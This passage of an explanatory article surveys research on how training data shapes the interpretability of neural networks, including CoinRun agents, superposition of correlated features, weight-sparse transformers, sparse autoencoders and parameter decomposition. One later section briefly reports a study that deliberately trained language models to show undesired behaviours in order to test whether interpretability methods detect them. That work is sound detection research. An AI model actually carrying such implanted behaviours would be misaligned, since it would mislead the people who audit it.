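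They then trained two networks on each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers rated eight features of every network without being told how many levels it had seen. All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. The other figures below are averages over the two networks and, for the ratings, over both researchers:

| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable |
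|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall trend is strong, but the two measures don't always rise together. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 points while the ratings did not improve. The ratings are also noisy. At 100 training levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of one network's features interpretable, while the other three ratings averaged 9%.

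Hilton and colleagues list two further problems. The raters could sometimes guess that a network had seen few levels, because its estimate of success rose so smoothly. The researchers also stopped rating once they thought the pattern was clear, which may have exaggerated the trend. They regard the figures as illustrative and call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

Their other observations fit the hypothesis only partly. The interpretable layer represented objects, whose arrangement the generator varies. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, as one might expect in a game with few distinct images. But when the researchers randomised the images as well, they still could not visualise what the layers responded to. They suspect diversity helps only if the task requires the network to deal with it.

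### Diversity is not separability

Diversity is the number of different situations in the data, while separability depends on how the parts of those situations combine. Training on more levels from CoinRun's generator increases both, because the network sees more examples and more combinations of walls, enemies and buzzsaws.

An experimenter could vary the diversity of the data and its range independence separately. A set of 100,000 levels in which every buzzsaw has an enemy beside it would be diverse, but the two dangers would never appear without each other. A set of nine levels could contain every combination of three buzzsaw positions and three enemy positions, which would make the positions range independent, but a network could easily memorise all nine.

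Hilton and colleagues' explanation predicts that in the first case the network should develop a readable feature, because it would have to generalise, but the feature might represent "buzzsaw with enemy" instead of either danger alone. Diversity would then determine whether features are readable, while separability would affect what each feature represents. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

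CoinRun already contains one fixed pairing, because the coin normally lies at the far right of the level, however many levels there are. Later experimenters trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin. The agents still ran competently to the right-hand end but often missed the coin. Hilton and colleagues' network had a recognisable coin feature, but such a feature doesn't show that the coin determines where an agent goes, rather than the end of the level.

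Other work supports the part of the hypothesis about generalisation. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that CoinRun agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that agents in other generated games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on training levels. Hilton and colleagues' interpretability ratings rose over roughly the same range, but neither benchmark measured interpretability.

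No direct replication seems to exist yet. A later study, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, trained a similarly reduced network on another game, Heist, but only on unlimited levels, because a small fixed set did not produce a successful agent. The study therefore can't show whether training on fewer levels would have made the features harder to interpret.

### Features that are easy to overlook

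Two networks that compute the same things may not have equally visible features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 yes-or-no inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

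The networks learned to give both answers perfectly, and the answers were statistically independent. Yet the easy answer explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer's activity than the hard one. In a plot of this activity along its two main directions, the points fell into two clusters that depended only on the easy answer. Someone who looked only at this plot would have missed that the network also computes the hard answer.

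The networks learned the easy answer first, but this explains only part of the difference. Training them on the hard answer first narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it. The difference disappeared when the measure also included activity that reflected the individual input patterns behind the hard answer. A network can therefore represent a hard feature in pieces, which a search for the complete feature would miss.

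How often a feature appears also affects how much of the variation in a network's activity it explains. Lampinen and colleagues compared features present in 50% of the examples with equally difficult ones present in 10%, and the rarer features explained less. Part of this difference may be arithmetic. If a feature shifts the activity by a fixed amount whenever it is present, it contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. This product is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 10%, so the rarer feature would look much weaker even if the network stored both in the same way.

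Comparing training sets is complicated because changing the data usually changes how common and how difficult each feature is. A method that finds the strongest directions may therefore return different features even when the computations haven't changed. On broad text, such a method would tend to miss the rare features first.

### Correlated features in superposition

Correlations between features change how a network stores them as well as how visible they are. Overlap between correlated features can help, whereas in the first section's example of superposition, the two features occurred independently, so their overlap could only cause errors.

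Suppose two words always appear together in a text, and a network has to store both in one neuron. It can give each word a weight of 1/√2 on the way in and the same weight on the way out. If f₁ and f₂ are 1 when the words are present and 0 otherwise, the network restores each of them as

½f₁ + ½f₂

This is correct whenever both words are present or both are absent. The squared input weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own neuron with a weight of 1, so weight decay favours sharing a neuron. But if one word appears alone, the network outputs both words at half strength.

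Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million chunks of text, then trained networks to compress each record into far fewer numbers and reconstruct it. Related words formed clusters when the network compressed each record to 200 numbers. With 800 numbers, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them.

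The overlap often helped. For example, "December" contributed to restoring "Christmas". The networks restored "Beatles" very poorly when it was the only word present, but other words improved the result in 81% of the chunks containing it. The months formed a circle because months close together in the calendar tend to appear in the same texts.

Word representations in one network also differed in how they overlapped. At the threshold the researchers chose, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear readout.

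These results suggest that correlated data make ablations harder to interpret. If "December" helps to restore "Christmas", removing the direction for "December" should harm the network's performance on both words, even if neither is part of the other's definition. A researcher could mistake this overlap for a shared function.

A regular shape can also form without such correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict in which direction one US city lies from another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained none of these correlations, but the network still arranged the cities like a map. It also used the map to solve the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when they kept only the directions in the network's representations that encoded the cities' coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions.

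Correlations in the data can also help interpretability, because they make separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten small networks for each kind of data. It measures the angles between the directions that each network uses for different classes, and how well these angles agree across networks. With six classes stored in two dimensions, the agreement was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for inputs correlated in pairs, and 0.92 for inputs that were all correlated. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the figures were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Correlated features may therefore be harder to separate, but more of what a researcher learns about them from one network may apply to others.

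### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also try to make a network interpretable regardless of its training data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

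They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that still performed well with all the others frozen at their average activity. At the same task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error.

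The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later in the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines whether the model closes the text with a double or single mark.

Even so, the circuit isn't isolated. Its four main components have 41 connections, of which the task uses 9. In a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, the main units have 283 connections but need only 4 for the task, and units left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace the first circuit without knowing its task in advance, but they doubt this is possible for the second.

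Understanding the nesting circuit made it possible to predict a new failure. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The full model did close long nested lists incorrectly, as did dense models of similar ability.

Training and running sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it does for dense models of comparable ability. The researchers had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. For more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several units that also do other things.

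In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether single weights have a describable purpose in any text, without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time and found the places where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

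Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it only at the positions where the rule applies reduces this increase to 0.002, the rule accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other positions reduces the increase to 0.009, they account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, above the threshold of 0.75. A rule also had to apply to no more than half of all positions.

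| Model | Training text | Weights with a good rule on the original text | Weights with a reliable rule on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse | Simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense | Simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense (Pythia-70m) | The Pile, a broad text collection | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so sparsity probably explains the difference between them. The table can't show whether code is easier to interpret than stories, or stories easier than broad text, because the models trained on them differ in more than their data. It does show that untested descriptions can be misleading, since most of the dense models' apparently interpretable weights failed when their descriptions were tested on new examples.

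### Searching for parts that neurons don't show

Another approach is to leave the network as it is and search for better units. The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity using a few active features from a large set. But the features it finds depend partly on its own random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different starting weights on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. In one example with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features matched.

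*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that common automatic interpretability scores were often similar for trained language models and models with random weights. Comparisons of training sets that use these scores therefore also need a baseline model with random weights.

Better descriptions may help, although the improvement is easy to overstate. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses AI agents to propose descriptions of features, test them on new prompts and revise them. A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote it. But each original description was ranked against up to four revised ones, and with four, a revised one would come first 80% of the time even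 if all five were equally good.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights instead of the activity. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes to another. The mixed copying network illustrates why this can help. Its first matrix is

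[[1, 1], [1, −1]] = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, −1]]

The first piece reads only the first number, and the second reads only the second, although both hidden neurons mix the two.

There are many other ways to split a matrix. The method looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, while keeping the number the network needs for any given input as small as possible. It must be possible to remove the unneeded pieces in any combination, including combinations that a separate search has chosen to do the most damage. Since the pieces needed depend on the input, the result depends partly on the data. If both numbers in the copying network are always present and vary, the network always needs at least two pieces, and counting them doesn't favour the split above over others.

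Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million weights, trained on part of The Pile. They found 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. That leaves 20,910 pairs to consider at one position, compared with almost 50 million in the whole model. Using few pieces at a time, like having modules, can therefore make a network easier to study. But different positions need different pieces, so understanding the whole model takes far more work than understanding one prediction.

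The number of pieces in use also depended little on how many the researchers allowed. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the limit eightfold, whereas competing methods kept finding more features.

The decomposition is still far from complete. With only the necessary pieces active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training computation. When the other pieces were partially removed at random, it did about as well as the original had after 27%. A short search for harmful combinations did fairly little damage to the model's predictions, but a longer search destroyed them.

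A circuit of 14 pieces was enough to predict the closing bracket in "< u, v >" when the researchers removed all the other pieces completely. The same circuit failed the strict test, in which a search could partly restore the other pieces in the most damaging way. A circuit that passed such a test for the same bracket slightly earlier in the text had 162 pieces. The smaller circuit includes some important steps, but it leaves out much of the network involved in the prediction.

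The researchers also edited one piece by hand so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects. The edit is therefore better evidence that they understood the piece than that editing by hand is the best way to change a model.

### Prospects for four kinds of training data

The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find inside a model, depending on how the model learned it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 language models to show undesired or unnatural behaviours, then tested whether interpretability methods could identify those behaviours. They made another 96 models by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another.

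How easily the methods worked depended heavily on the training objective, the behaviour, the model's architecture and how the researchers had generated the data. Much of the variation remained after they allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. A behaviour was often harder to find when the researchers mixed its data into the model's broader training than when they trained on that data separately afterwards. Methods that work on a narrowly trained behaviour may therefore fail on one the model learned along with everything else.

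"Narrow" can mean two different things here. A hundred game levels are narrow because a network can memorise them. Python code is a narrow subject, but a large collection of it contains endless new programs. The diversity hypothesis predicts trouble only in the first case. The following table separates what researchers have measured from what one can reasonably infer:

| Training data | Measured | Inferred |
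|---|---|---|
| Narrow, with few examples | CoinRun networks trained on 100 levels had few readable features and did poorly on new levels | Features will often reflect memorised shortcuts |
| Correlated | Words that occur together overlap in small networks | Ablations will often affect several variables at once |
| Independently varied | Small networks separated range-independent variables under suitable constraints | Prospects are best if the examples are also too many to memorise |
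| Broad web text | Large language models have partly separate neurons for some kinds of task | Common functions will be easier to isolate than rare ones, or than those that usually occur together |

CoinRun with 100,000 levels doesn't fit into one row, because its levels are both numerous and varied in their combinations. It suggests that generated data can produce readable features, but doesn't show whether the number of levels or their variety is responsible. Independent variation alone is probably not enough, since the small "what" and "where" networks also needed constraints on activity.

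Broad web text is the most important case and the hardest to predict. It is too large and diverse for a model to rely on memorising a few situations, which should favour general features. But it also preserves the correlations of ordinary writing, so many combinations of content and context are rare. Arithmetic may appear in thousands of contexts, while a particular legal argument appears almost only in documents about one country. Training would then favour representing arithmetic separately from its contexts, but would put much less pressure on the model to separate the argument from the country.

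The experiment suggested in the previous section, which varies how often two subjects occur in the same text, could test this too. Researchers would have to keep each subject equally common, since frequency alone affects how visible a feature is. If separability matters, models trained on more varied combinations of the two subjects should use fewer of the same parts for both, and damaging the parts used for one subject should impair the other less.
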